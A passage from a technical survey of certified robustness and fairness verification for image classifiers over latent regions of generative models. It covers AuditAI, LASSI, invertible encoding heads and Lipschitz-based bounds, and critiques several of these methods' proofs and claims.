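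The proof also contains a mistake. When only some coordinates vary, the appendix divides the units of the head's first layer into two groups. It computes intervals for one group from the varying coordinates, and single values for the other from the fixed coordinates. This works only if no unit depends on both kinds of coordinate, but the proof assumes a fully connected layer, where every unit can depend on all of them.

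The glasses detector shows how a certificate can be wrong. Its second hidden unit is h₂ = ReLU(z₂ − z₁), where z₁ is pose and z₂ is glasses. For the photograph with code (0.2, 1.0), raising pose to 0.6 lowers h₂ to 0.4. If the appendix's method assigned this unit to the fixed glasses coordinate, it would ignore pose and treat h₂ as a constant 1. A head that reports glasses whenever h₂ exceeds 0.5 would then be certified, even though it fails at a pose of 0.6.

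One can fix this by treating each fixed coordinate as an interval of zero width and propagating the whole code through the layer as usual. For h₂ and ε = 0.4, IBP then gives the correct range from 0.4 to 1.2. With this change, a bound below zero proves the specification for every code in S. The mistake probably didn't affect the experiments, which computed the bounds with the auto_LiRPA library.

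### The rule for new images

Each certificate applies to the region around one image's code, but an end-user will have new images. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore propose a rule for deciding whether a new image is within the verified range. For the coordinate that a unit test varies, they take the range from z − ε to z + ε around each training image's value z. They suggest pooling these ranges into one interval, for example by using the mean and standard deviation of their end points. If the training values have mean m and standard deviation s, this interval runs from

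m − s − ε to m + s + ε

The specification sheet lists the interval for each test. The end-user encodes a new image and uses the classifier if the image's value lies inside the interval.

This interval isn't a certificate. A training face's certificate covers other poses only with that face's own values for hair, lighting and everything else in the code. A new face with a similar pose has different values for these, so its code almost certainly lies outside every verified region. Verifying a region that includes all values of the other coordinates wouldn't help, because it would contain faces with and without glasses, and a glasses detector should not give the same answer for both.

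The interval can even include poses that no certificate covers. Suppose half the training faces have a pose value of −1 and half have 1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. With ε = 0.5, the certificates cover at most the values from −1.5 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1.5. The pooled interval runs from −1.5 to 1.5, so it also includes 0.

The formula also uses every training image, whether or not its proof succeeded, so a good head and a useless one would get the same interval if they shared an encoder and an ε. The verified error on the specification sheet does distinguish them. It also provides a valid estimate for new images that resemble the test set, since about the same share of them should have provable regions of their own. For the pose test at ε = 0.5, that share is 99%. The estimate doesn't identify which images are in the remaining 1%, and it may be wrong for images from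 a different camera or hospital.

A sound rule would verify the new image's own code. The end-user would encode the image, place a region around its code and propagate bounds through the head, which takes little computation for five layers. This requires access to the head's weights. The user could then reject any prediction that lacks a proof. Since a new image has no label, the proof can show only that the prediction is constant over the region. As Brau and colleagues point out, if a model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that the model stays wrong nearby.

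### Attacks on pixels

A latent certificate may give no protection against small changes to pixels. Suppose a region allows pose to vary but fixes the glasses coordinate at 1.0. Faint noise in the photograph might move that coordinate to 0.98, which puts the code outside the region. A region along one axis may therefore exclude the codes of some images in every pixel ball, however small.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues changed the brightness of tower pictures directly in the pixels, then tested pixel attacks on the changed pictures. Of 1,000 images with an AuditAI certificate, they counted 96 as attackable at a latent radius of 0.5 and 85 at 1.5. They conclude that the certificates are robust and that the results also hold under real pixel perturbations.

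The test doesn't support this conclusion, because it used CROWN-IBP to decide which images were attackable. CROWN-IBP doesn't search for attacks, and its proofs can fail for safe images. The figures of 96 and 85 are therefore upper limits on the number of attackable images, and the true number could be zero. The proofs succeeded for the other 904 and 915 images. If the bounds were computed from the pixels through both the encoder and the head, these images have pixel certificates, but the certificates come from this calculation and not from the latent proofs.

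The value of these pixel certificates depends on their radius, which the paper doesn't state. Almost any image passes if the radius is small enough. Proofs for 90% of images would be surprising at the usual radii, since the encoders apparently had no certified training. Either the radius was tiny or the bounds didn't include the encoder. The paper also doesn't include a comparison with an ordinary head or with images that lack a latent certificate, so the test can't show whether latent certificates make pixel attacks harder. The difference between 96 and 85 is small enough to be due to chance.

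Cemgil and colleagues provide clearer evidence that the encoder can be the weak point. They froze a VAE's encoder and trained a linear classifier on its codes to recognise coloured digits. A linear classifier is the easiest kind to verify because a formula gives the exact distance from any code to the decision boundary. The classifier was 93.8% accurate on unaltered images, but an attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.1 moved the codes far enough to cross the boundary, cutting accuracy to 5.8%.

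Their training term for consistent round trips raised accuracy considerably, to 97.3% on unaltered images and 88.1% under the same attack. At twice the attack radius, accuracy was 54.8%. Training took about 1.5 times as long, and the quality of the generated images fell somewhat. The accuracy gains suggest that better round trips can also make an encoder less sensitive to pixel noise, though not for every task. On celebrity faces, accuracy under attack was 85.2% for baldness but only 3.6% for smiling. The figures for accuracy under attack come from specific attacks, so they aren't guarantees.

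### From latent balls to pixel balls

To turn a latent certificate into a pixel certificate, one needs a limit on how much the encoder can amplify a change. An encoder has Lipschitz constant L if

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of images x and x′. Suppose the head gives the same class throughout a ball of radius r around e(x). Every image within a distance r/L of x then encodes into that ball, so the classifier gives all of them the same class. With r = 0.5 and L = 10, the pixel radius is 0.05. The ball has to extend in every latent direction. A region that varies only pose has zero radius in the other directions, so this argument gives a pixel radius of zero.

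A useful value for L is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid upper bound, but Brau and colleagues note that it is usually far too high. For ten layers with a constant of 2 each, the product is 1,024, which reduces the pixel radius in the example to about 0.0005. Standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite constant over all possible inputs, though one can still look for a constant that holds only near a given image.

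Underestimating L is worse than overestimating it, because it makes the calculated radius too large, so the certificate may be false. This can happen even with established methods. The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in the code of GloRo, a method for training certifiable networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples within that radius were common.

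GenEllips, the method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026), starts with an image encoder that is already somewhat resistant to attacks and trains a few extra layers so that the codes of each class form a roughly Gaussian cluster. The classifier compares a code's distances from the clusters, accounting for each cluster's shape, size and frequency. A formula gives the latent radius within which the classifier's answer can't change. Dividing this radius by the encoder's local constant gives the radius in pixel space.

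The latent formula is exact even if the clusters aren't Gaussian, because it depends only on the fitted shapes. The weak step is the local constant, which GenEllips estimates with CLEVER. CLEVER estimates how steep the function can get by measuring its gradient at random points near the image. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound".

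His counterexample adds a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network that rounds each pixel to one of a fixed number of levels. The staircase is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero at the random points CLEVER samples, and the network appears perfectly robust even though it is about as easy to fool as before. Replacing the jumps with very steep ramps gives the function a finite Lipschitz constant, but random points will still almost always miss the ramps.

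The results for GenEllips are therefore estimates of certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 90.14%, and estimated certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 was 78.2%, compared with 60.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, GenEllips reached 45.7%, while a method based on diffusion models reached 67.0% but took about 13 times as long per image. The comparison favours GenEllips because the earlier methods use randomized smoothing, whose certificates hold with a stated confidence, while a sampled Lipschitz constant gives no such assurance. GenEllips has no generator, and Emmanouilidis and colleagues leave semantic changes to future work.

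Another approach avoids L by propagating a box of pixels through the encoder. *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) does this in CIVET, a certified training method for VAEs. A VAE's encoder returns a normal distribution for each image, so IBP can bound the mean and standard deviation of each latent coordinate. CIVET then finds a latent box that contains at least a chosen share of every distribution within those bounds.

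For example, suppose a VAE has one latent coordinate, and for every image in the pixel box its mean lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and its standard deviation is at most 0.2. The interval from about −0.24 to 0.64 then contains at least 95% of the probability for any of those images. With 64 coordinates, each interval must contain about 99.92% to give 95% overall, so the intervals have to be wider.

CIVET next propagates the latent box through the decoder to get an upper limit on the VAE's reconstruction error. The limit holds with at least the chosen probability for every image in the pixel box. It doesn't certify a class, but propagating the same box through a task head could certify a classifier against pixel noise. If the classifier used only the mean of each code, as many do, the certificate would hold with certainty.

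The experiments suggest that the encoder and decoder need training for this purpose. On CIFAR-10 with a pixel radius of 8/255, the certified mean squared error was 0.2098 for an ordinary VAE and 0.0153 for one trained with CIVET. CIVET raised the error on unaltered images from 0.0041 to 0.0062 and the training time from 45 to 296 minutes. Xu and colleagues also tested a VAE with a limited Lipschitz constant, which had a certified error of 0.0267 and an error of 0.0112 on unaltered images. The encoders and decoders had only four layers each, so it is unclear how well these bounds would work for the much larger encoders in AuditAI.

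A valid Lipschitz constant L for the encoder would also help connect generated images with real photographs. Suppose a photograph x of a turned head is within a pixel distance d of the generated image g(z), and that encoding g(z) gives a code within δ of z. The photograph's code is then within L · d + δ of z, so a latent region that extends this far around z in every direction covers the photograph as well as the generated image. With L = 10, d = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 5.1, of which 5 comes from the mismatch between the photograph and the generated image.

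## Invertible links between images, features and latent codes

If the encoder and generator are exact inverses, a proof about codes also covers the images generated from them. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) gets this property from a normalizing flow. Hanspal and Lomuscio instead make the link between a classifier's internal features and the latent code exact. Their method can verify an existing classifier without passing a set of inputs through a generator or the classifier's first layers.

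### Similar people as a segment of codes

LASSI, the method of Peychev and colleagues, certifies individual fairness, the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly. For a model M and a photograph x, it requires that

M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ similar to x

For example, a smile detector should give the same answer for all versions of a photograph that differ only in skin tone. The answer can be wrong as long as it stays the same, as in AuditAI's example of a unit test.

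In this method, a regulator decides when two people count as similar. A data producer converts photographs into representations, which are lists of numbers that should barely change between similar people. Data consumers then train their own classifiers on these representations.

The regulator's definition of similarity uses a flow called Glow and a direction a in its latent space. For skin tone, Peychev and colleagues averaged the codes of CelebA photographs labelled "pale skin" and subtracted the average code of the others. The people similar to a photograph with code z are the images that Glow generates from the segment

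z + ta for t between −ε and ε

Most of the experiments use ε = 1, so the code can move in either direction by the full average difference between the two groups. To vary several attributes at once, one adds a multiple of each attribute's direction to the code and limits the Euclidean length of the vector of multiples to ε.

Because Glow is invertible, its code for a colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers. A fully connected network R reduces these to a representation of 512 numbers, and a linear classifier C predicts the class from the representation.

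### Training the representation

R should place all the codes on a person's segment close together. Its training loss therefore includes the largest distance that the representation moves along the segment:

L_adv = max ‖R(z) − R(z′)‖ over all z′ on the segment

Peychev and colleagues estimate this maximum from ten random points. Random search works well in one dimension but, like any attack, provides no guarantee by itself.

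R could reduce L_adv to zero by giving everyone the same representation, so the loss also includes the cross-entropy of an auxiliary classifier, which plays the role of AuditAI's L_task. R could also reduce L_adv by shrinking all its outputs, much as an encoder could lower AuditAI's loss by stretching its codes. R's final layer prevents this by normalising the outputs to mean 0 and variance 1. If the producer doesn't know what the consumers will predict, a third term rewards representations from which another network can reconstruct the original code.

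### Center smoothing

The next step is to prove a limit on how far the representation moves along the segment. Ordinary randomized smoothing can't do this, because it takes a vote among classes, whereas R returns vectors. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) replaces the most frequent class with the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. A few extreme outputs don't affect this centre, though they could pull an average far away.

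LASSI adds noise only to t, with a standard deviation of 0.65, so all the noisy codes lie on one line through z. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw 10,000 noisy values of t and compute the representation for each.
2. Choose as the centre r the representation with the smallest median distance to the others. Finding the exact smallest ball can be very expensive, and this shortcut gives a ball at most twice as large.
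3. Draw new samples and find a radius ρ such that the ball of radius ρ around r contains a required share of them.

The ball must contain a large enough share of the outputs that it would still contain more than half of them if the noise were centred on any other point of the segment. When the centre of the noise moves by ε, an event with probability p still has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ). With ε = 1 and σ = 0.65, the share has to be about 94%, plus a small allowance for sampling error.

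A similar person with code z′ has a smallest ball centred on r′. This ball contains at least half of the outputs for noise centred on z′, and the ball around r contains more than half of the same outputs. The two balls must therefore overlap, so the distance between r and r′ is at most the sum of the two radii. The smallest ball's radius can't exceed ρ, so the distance is at most 2ρ. With the shortcut in step 2, the limit is 3ρ. Peychev and colleagues call this limit d_cs.

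The noise also produces codes outside the range the regulator chose. About 12% of draws fall outside the segment when the noise is centred on the original photograph, and half do when it is centred on one end. R must therefore be stable over a wider range than the specification covers.

### Comparing two radii

The consumer applies ordinary randomized smoothing to C at the point r, which gives a radius d_rs within which the predicted class is constant. If d_cs < d_rs, the smoothed representations of all similar people lie within that radius, so they all get the same predicted class. For example, if ρ is 1.2, then d_cs is 3.6, so a classifier with d_rs = 5 passes the test and one with d_rs = 3 fails.

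For this test, the consumer needs only r and d_cs from the producer, not the weights of R. The center smoothing guarantee holds with 99% confidence and the randomized smoothing guarantee with 99.9%, so the combined certificate holds with at least 98.9% confidence. It applies to the smoothed model, so anyone who deploys the model has to draw samples for every prediction. Evaluating one photograph took up to 6 seconds, so Peychev and colleagues tested every 64th image of CelebA's test set, 312 in all.

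One step of the proof depends on Glow's exact inverse, because the image generated from z′ must encode back to z′. The proof also requires *a* to be the same for everyone. Under these two conditions, adding noise along the line through z′ gives the same codes as adding shifted noise along the line through z.

### Results on faces

The table compares LASSI's results on smile detection with those of an ordinary model and a model also trained on generated images of similar people. Each cell gives accuracy, then certified fairness (the share of test images with a certificate). All figures are averages over five training runs.

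| Attributes varied | Ordinary training | With generated images | LASSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | 86.3% / 0.6% | 85.7% / 12.2% | 85.9% / 98.0% |
| Age | 86.3% / 38.2% | 85.9% / 43.0% | 86.3% / 98.8% |
| Blond hair | 86.3% / 3.4% | 86.6% / 9.4% | 86.4% / 94.7% |
| Makeup | 86.3% / 0.4% | 85.3% / 13.7% | 85.6% / 91.3% |
| Skin tone, age and blond hair | 86.2% / 0.0% | 86.4% / 3.6% | 85.5% / 86.5% |

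For skin tone, certified fairness rises from 0.6% to 98.0%, while accuracy falls by 0.4 points, less than the variation between runs. A certified answer can still be wrong, so these percentages aren't comparable with AuditAI's verified errors. However, at most 14.1% of answers were wrong and 2.0% were uncertified, so at least 83.9% were both correct and certified.

Although the ordinary model's certified fairness was only 0.6%, it gave both ends of the skin-tone segment the same class as the original photograph for 78.4% of the images. LASSI raised this share to 99.6%. LASSI training therefore made the model more consistent, but much of the gain in certified fairness probably comes from making the model easier to certify.

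The two radii show why the ordinary model was hard to certify. On validation images, its average d_cs for skin tone was 33. Since each of the 512 outputs has a variance of 1, the representations of two unrelated people are typically about 32 apart. So center smoothing could not rule out that changing skin tone moved the representation as far as swapping in a different person. At the noise level chosen for this model, randomized smoothing could certify a radius of at most about 38, even if the classifier gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same class.

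LASSI also worked when the producer didn't know the task. Peychev and colleagues trained a representation without class labels, then used it for seven tasks, including detecting lipstick and wavy hair. With all three attributes varied, certified fairness was between 80.4% and 87.0%. On a harder task with another dataset, sorting faces into nine age groups, LASSI certified 65.9% of images. Its accuracy was 41.5%, compared with 42.2% for the ordinary model, which had no certificates.

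With the same training settings, certified fairness for skin tone fell to 70.6% on larger images (128 by 128 pixels) and varied by 14 points between runs.

The choice of the direction a also had a large effect on the share of images with certificates. For the ordinary smile detector, the share was 0.6% when a was the average difference between the two groups, 34.0% when a was perpendicular to the boundary of a linear classifier for pale skin, and 89.0% when a was computed in a third way. All three directions are meant to represent skin tone, so a regulator's choice among them can matter as much as how the producer trains the model.

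### What the flow costs

Peychev and colleagues report some of the comparisons that are missing for AuditAI. On smile detection, a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, was 90.9% accurate on photographs. A fully connected network was 87.2% accurate on Glow codes, and LASSI was 85.9% accurate with skin tone varied. Most of the loss therefore comes from working with codes rather than from the fairness training. On the validation images, the ResNet-18 was ahead on all seven tasks tested, by 1.8 to 4.6 points.

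An invertible encoder discards no information, so the codes must hold it in a form that is harder to use. The architectures also differ, and a convolutional network can exploit the layout of an image in a way that a fully connected one can't. A better network for Glow codes might close part of the gap.

The size of the code is less of a problem for LASSI than for most verifiers, because the region is a segment whatever the code's length, and the number of samples that smoothing needs doesn't depend on that length. Bound propagation might also be feasible, since only R and C come after the code, and it would give a certificate without sampling error. Peychev and colleagues report results only for smoothing.

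A flow's inverse can also fail on a real computer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) tested a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 by encoding images and decoding them again. The average error was 0.00006 on CIFAR-10, but on three other sets of natural images, between 25% and 39% of the reconstructions had an infinite error.

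These failures come from affine coupling, a type of layer that multiplies part of its input by a factor and then adds a shift. The inverse subtracts the shift and divides by the same factor. If ten layers each multiply a value by 0.1, its contribution shrinks by a factor of ten billion, and rounding erases it when the layers add their shifts. The inverse can't restore the lost digits. Layers that only add a shift, like those in VeriFlow, are more stable because they never shrink a value.

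Training a flow on likelihood keeps the inverse stable near the training images, which should help with LASSI's faces. This doesn't guarantee stability, because Behrmann and colleagues also found broken pixels in images sampled from a flow trained on CelebA. A small rounding error would move a code off the segment, but the gap between d_cs and d_rs can usually make up for that. If the inverse fails, however, the certificate has no valid image to apply to. An easy way to look for such failures is to generate a few images from each segment and encode them again.

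### Smoothing without a generator

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* adds more noise to each image along the directions in which similar training images vary most, and little or none along the others. It computes these directions from the 500 most similar training images, without a flow or any other generator. In a test on 100 CelebA photographs at a noise level of 0.5, a smile detector had a certified accuracy of 92%, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing.

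These figures are less comparable than their shared noise level of 0.5 suggests. Ordinary smoothing adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every pixel value, whereas the new method multiplies the variation among the neighbouring images by 0.5, and that variation may be much smaller in most directions.

The certified region also differs from LASSI's in that it consists of the original photograph plus weighted pixel differences between its neighbours. A point far from the centre may therefore look more like a double exposure than like the same face with another skin tone. The directions are also unlabelled, so a regulator could not ask for skin tone in particular.

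The certificate also holds the original image's noise distribution fixed as the input moves. In practice, a similar image would have its own neighbours and noise distribution, so the classifier could classify it differently without contradicting the certificate. LASSI avoids this by using the same direction for every image.

### An invertible head on a classifier's features

LASSI's classifier has to work with flow codes. Hanspal and Lomuscio keep a classifier that takes images and build the latent space on its internal features. They split the classifier at one of its layers, so that the first part, F, turns an image into features and the remaining layers, T, turn the features into class scores. They then attach an encoding head h, a small invertible network that turns the same features into a latent code:

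classifier: x → F(x) → T(F(x)), the class scores

latent code: x → F(x) → h(F(x)) = z

Because h is invertible, h⁻¹(z) recovers the features from the code z, and the class scores are T(h⁻¹(z)). The verifier therefore passes the latent region through only h⁻¹ and T.

In AuditAI's terms, F and h together form the shared encoder, and h⁻¹ and T form the task head. This task head needs no training because it gives the same scores as the original classifier for every image. If F and T stay unchanged, the certificate applies to the original classifier and clean accuracy doesn't fall.

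A decoder, usually trained as part of a VAE, learns to reconstruct images from the latent codes, so it can show what the codes represent as images. The decoder is not used in the proof, but it can turn counterexamples into images afterwards.

A single fully connected layer was usually enough for the encoding head, but its inverse must not turn small changes in the codes into large changes in the features. Suppose the head turns two features, u and v, into the codes z₁ = u + v and z₂ = u + 1.01v. Then v = 100(z₂ − z₁), so changing z₂ by 0.01 changes v by 1. A small latent region would then cover a wide range of features, and the proof would probably fail. In general, if s is the smallest singular value of the weight matrix, a change of ε in the code can correspond to a change of ε/s in the features. Hanspal and Lomuscio check the singular values for this reason. *Certified Invertibility in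 Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (2023) gives a more general test, which computes the largest region around an input where a trained network is locally invertible.

### Proof times with and without a decoder

To measure the savings, Hanspal and Lomuscio tested whether a classifier that labels CelebA faces as male or female gives the same label when the head turns. As in Mirman and colleagues' experiments, each latent region was a segment between the codes of two views. They ran 100 such queries with the encoding head and with decoders of three sizes placed before the classifier, all with the same verifier. The table gives the results for 64-by-64-pixel images, including the average time per successful proof.

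| Network before the class scores | Activations in the proof | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder and full classifier | 5,000 | 61 (6.8 s) | 39 | 0 |
| Deep decoder and full classifier | 27,000 | 64 (22.3 s) | 29 | 7 |
| ResNet-18 decoder and full classifier | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 |
| Inverse head, 32-number code | 64 | 99 (0.4 s) | 1 | 0 |
| Inverse head, 64-number code | 192 | 94 (0.5 s) | 6 | 0 |
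| Inverse head, 192-number code | 576 | 88 (1.1 s) | 12 | 0 |
| Inverse head, 392-number code | 1,300 | 91 (2.7 s) | 9 | 0 |

With the shortest code, the verifier proved 99 queries safe in 0.4 seconds each. It needed 22.3 seconds per proof with the deep decoder and proved nothing with the ResNet-18 decoder, where undecided queries ran for about 800 seconds. The number of activations explains most of the difference, because each activation that can be on or off within the region may double the number of cases to check.

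Leaving out the decoder explains only part of the reduction in proof time. For images of 128 by 128 pixels, the classifier accounted for about 72,000 of the 86,000 activations in the arrangement with the small decoder. The average proof took 32.8 seconds in that arrangement, compared with 0.4 to 1.9 seconds for the encoding head, so much of the reduction must come from skipping the classifier's first layers.

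The method also scaled to deeper classifiers. For ResNet-18 networks that recognised traffic signs or computer-rendered furniture from changing viewpoints, the verifier proved 92 to 96 of 100 queries safe, in 1.9 to 4.7 seconds each. None of these classifiers needed certified training.

Proofs that include a decoder remain difficult. In 2026, *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* reported proofs for 44% of 600 properties when the calculation included the encoder, decoder and task model. These properties concern noise in transmitted codes, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those for head rotation.

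### Why the two arrangements verify different inputs

Speed can't explain the whole difference between 61 and 99 proofs. With the small decoder, the verifier decided all 100 queries and found 39 of them unsafe, so more time would not have produced more proofs. An attack on the same segments also lowered the classifier's accuracy more through the decoders (from 92% to between 64% and 69%) than through the encoding heads (to between 87% and 91%).

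The decoder arrangement tests the classifier on reconstructed images, so even the two ends of the segment are imperfect copies of the original photographs. If a copy is so blurred that the classifier mislabels it, the query counts as unsafe, even if the classifier labels the photograph itself correctly. The encoding head starts from the features of the real photographs, so reconstruction quality doesn't affect the result.

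A decoder can also make a classifier look better than it is. If the decoder never generates glasses, a proof over its images can't reveal that glasses cause the classifier to make mistakes. With an encoding head, a change to an image that leaves its code the same must also leave its features the same, because h is invertible, so the classifier's scores don't change.

Between the two ends of the segment, however, the encoding head gives less information about images. The segment has no width, so it almost certainly does not contain the codes of real photographs at intermediate angles, and it may not contain those of the decoder's images either. LASSI's flow solves this problem for generated images, but here only the link between features and codes is exact.

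The segment may depend little on the generative model. A head made of a single fully connected layer without an activation function maps straight lines to straight lines, so the latent segment corresponds to the straight line between the features of the two photographs, whatever weights the head has learned. If T were also linear and gave the right answer at both ends, it would give the right answer at every point in between. T isn't linear, but with only 64 activations it may be nearly linear, which could help to explain the 99 proofs.

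Larger regions were much harder to verify. For an ℓ∞ ball around a 32-number code, the verifier succeeded on fewer than 10% of queries even at a radius of 0.01, in a space where each coordinate has a standard deviation of about 1. It did better on intervals along single coordinates. When Hanspal and Lomuscio had trained a coordinate to represent a particular change, such as rotation, many images were safe over almost the coordinate's full range.

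### Counterexamples that disappear in the image

When a query is unsafe, the verifier returns a code z\* for which the scores T(h⁻¹(z\*)) are wrong. The counterexample is spurious if the decoder turns this code into an image that the classifier labels correctly. On CelebA, the classifier mislabeled the decoded image for only 34% of the counterexamples, compared with 85% for traffic signs and 70% for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The CelebA figure may be based on few cases, since the verifier found at most 12 unsafe queries per 100 with any of the encoding heads for 64-pixel faces.

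T still gives a wrong answer on the features in a spurious counterexample, but it is unknown whether any realistic image produces them. A failed query is therefore weaker evidence against the classifier than it would be if the proof included a decoder, because every genuine counterexample would then come with an image that the classifier gets wrong.

Hanspal and Lomuscio start a gradient search from each spurious code to look for a nearby code whose image does fool the classifier. This raised the share of valid counterexamples to 100% on CelebA, 92% on traffic signs and 96% on Fashion-MNIST. The search was also much shorter than one started from an ordinary code, with a median of about 3 steps instead of 174 on CelebA. The verifier's spurious counterexamples therefore still help to locate real failures.

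### When the classifier helps define its own specification

The latent region depends on F, which is part of the classifier under test. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge this concern. They reply that one can regard F and h together as an independent encoder, and h⁻¹ as a less compute-intensive substitute for running the decoder and then F. On this view, the method does the same thing as placing a decoder before the classifier.

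The substitution is exact only if F(g(z)) = h⁻¹(z), meaning that the image generated from a code has the features that the inverse head computes from that code. Applying h to both sides gives h(F(g(z))) = z, so mapping the generated image back to a code must return z. The spurious counterexamples show that this equality doesn't hold in practice, and that the two sets of features sometimes differ enough to change the predicted class.

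The difference matters most when F is at fault. Suppose a classifier's first layers handle a face correctly from the front and from the side but produce badly wrong features at 45 degrees. Those features then lie far from the line between the features of the other two views, so the proof doesn't cover them. A good decoder would generate the face at 45 degrees, and passing that image through F would expose the failure.

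The dependence on F also makes classifiers hard to compare. Each has its own features and latent space, so verifying "the same" turn of the head on two classifiers means verifying different regions. Retraining a classifier also changes the region.

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) has a similar dependence but doesn't require training a generator. It uses models that place images and text in a common embedding space. A text prompt defines a direction of change in this space, and a formula gives the interval along that direction over which the prediction stays constant. An auditor can therefore test changes for which there are too few images to train a generator. But if the model represents a word in the prompt incorrectly, the certificate covers the wrong change.

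### Where the head can go

An invertible head can't change the number of dimensions, so the code is as long as the features at the layer where the classifier splits. Splitting at an early layer usually makes the code much longer and leaves more layers to verify. Hanspal and Lomuscio also found it harder to train a long code so that single coordinates controlled separate changes while the decoder still produced good images.

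Splitting near the end of the classifier causes the opposite problem, because the network may already have discarded everything that doesn't help with its task. For example, the last features of a classifier that labels faces as male or female may hold too little information about pose for any decoder to redraw the head at the right angle. The best place to split is therefore a layer that is small enough to verify but still retains the change of interest, and some classifiers may not have one.

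In that case, the classifier may have to be trained jointly with the encoding head and decoder, so that its features keep the missing information. As with AuditAI, the certificate then applies only to the new classifier, whose accuracy could differ from the old one's.

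## How well latent regions match real semantic changes

A proof over a latent region applies to a real change, such as a head turning, only if the codes in the region represent that change. The verifier can't check this because it receives the region only as a set of numbers, so someone has to compare images generated from the codes with real images of the change.

### Coverage and precision

Coverage is the share of the real variation that a latent region includes. A "pose" region has incomplete coverage if it stops at 20 degrees but people turn their heads by 40. Precision is the share of the region that shows only the intended change. Smeared faces that no camera would record lower precision, as do faces that gain glasses as they turn.

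Low coverage makes a successful proof misleading, because the classifier will receive images that the proof leaves out, and the verifier's output doesn't show this. Low precision does no harm to a successful proof, which covers the right images along with some irrelevant ones, but it makes a failed proof hard to interpret. The classifier may have erred only on an image that can't occur, or it may have been right to change its answer. Low precision also harms certified training. If some images in a "pose" region have glasses and others don't, training a glasses detector to give a constant answer over the region teaches it to ignore glasses.

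Enlarging a region usually raises coverage and lowers precision. Wong and Kolter prefer a region that is too large to one that is too small, because the smaller one leaves out real threats. That choice suits attacks better than proofs, because a larger region is also harder to verify.

### Segments, intervals and balls

The shape of a region affects both properties.

| Region | What it requires | Coverage | Precision |
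|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | Two images that differ in the intended way, or one image and a direction | Misses real images that lie slightly off the line | Good near a real image, uncertain further away |
| Interval on chosen axes | Coordinates that each control one named change | Up to the full range of the named change, but nothing stored in other coordinates | Depends on how cleanly each coordinate controls its change |
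| Ball | One image | Small changes of every kind | Low if some directions change the correct class |

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, which introduced a system called GCert, raises several objections to latent segments between two images. Testing a dog's change from lying to standing requires pictures of the same dog in both positions. A segment between two views of a face may also change the person's apparent gender, and a segment between a picture and a copy rotated by 30 degrees may pass through a picture rotated by 90 degrees.

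An auditor needs only one photograph to define an interval along an axis, so they can test a rotated view of an object that the dataset shows from only one side. Hanspal and Lomuscio clip each interval to the range that contains most of the codes on that axis, which prevents a large ε from including extreme values that the decoder rarely received in training.

A ball in latent space doesn't require naming a change or finding a direction for it, but it is very hard to verify. Hanspal and Lomuscio show example images from balls with radii of 0.1 and 0.3, and the images vary more at the larger radius. Few of their proofs succeeded even at a radius of 0.01, and the successful ones covered very little visible change.

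### How researchers find a direction

LASSI's main experiments use the simplest direction for an attribute, the mean code of images with the attribute minus the mean code of images without it. This direction also includes any other average difference between the two groups. Suppose one latent coordinate represents skin tone and another represents makeup, and the pale faces in a dataset average 2 higher on skin tone and 1 higher on makeup than the other faces. The direction is then (2, 1), so moving along a segment in this direction adds makeup as it lightens the skin.

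Another way is to train a linear classifier to detect the attribute from the code, then move the code perpendicular to the decision boundary. For normally distributed codes with the same covariance matrix Σ in both groups, the best direction for the classifier is Σ⁻¹ times the difference in means. If both coordinates have a variance of 1 within each group and a correlation of 0.5, this gives (2, 0), which changes skin tone alone. The makeup coordinate is zero because makeup adds no information about the label beyond what skin tone provides. If the coordinates were uncorrelated within the groups, the direction would be (2, 1) again, so a linear classifier reduces this kind of leakage only in some cases. It can also rely on a faint feature that predicts the label well but hardly changes the picture.

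Peychev and colleagues tested both kinds of direction, and the choice greatly affected the share of images with a fairness certificate. Part of this effect may come from the lengths of the segments, which also differed. For a difference in means, the segment extended the length of that difference either way. A decision boundary doesn't provide a length, so they set it to 10.

Another method searches for latent directions to which a trained classifier is sensitive. These directions have no names, so someone has to look at the generated images to work out what each one changes.

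With enough labels, one can instead train a coordinate to represent a chosen change. For a yes-or-no attribute such as a beard, Hanspal and Lomuscio add a classification loss that makes 0 on one coordinate mean no beard and 1 a full beard. For continuous changes such as pose, they use a different training procedure and need images in which the change is known. They create one dataset by applying known rotations and distortions to traffic signs and blending them into city scenes, and another by rendering 3D models of furniture from known angles.

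### Finding axes without labels

Training on unlabelled images can't identify semantic axes without further assumptions. Suppose a generator has two independent latent coordinates, pose p and lighting q, each with a standard normal distribution. Define two new coordinates:

u = (p + q)/√2 and v = (p − q)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and have standard normal distributions. A second generator that takes u and v and converts them back to p and q before drawing the picture produces the same images with the same probabilities. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two generators, even though changing u changes pose and lighting together.

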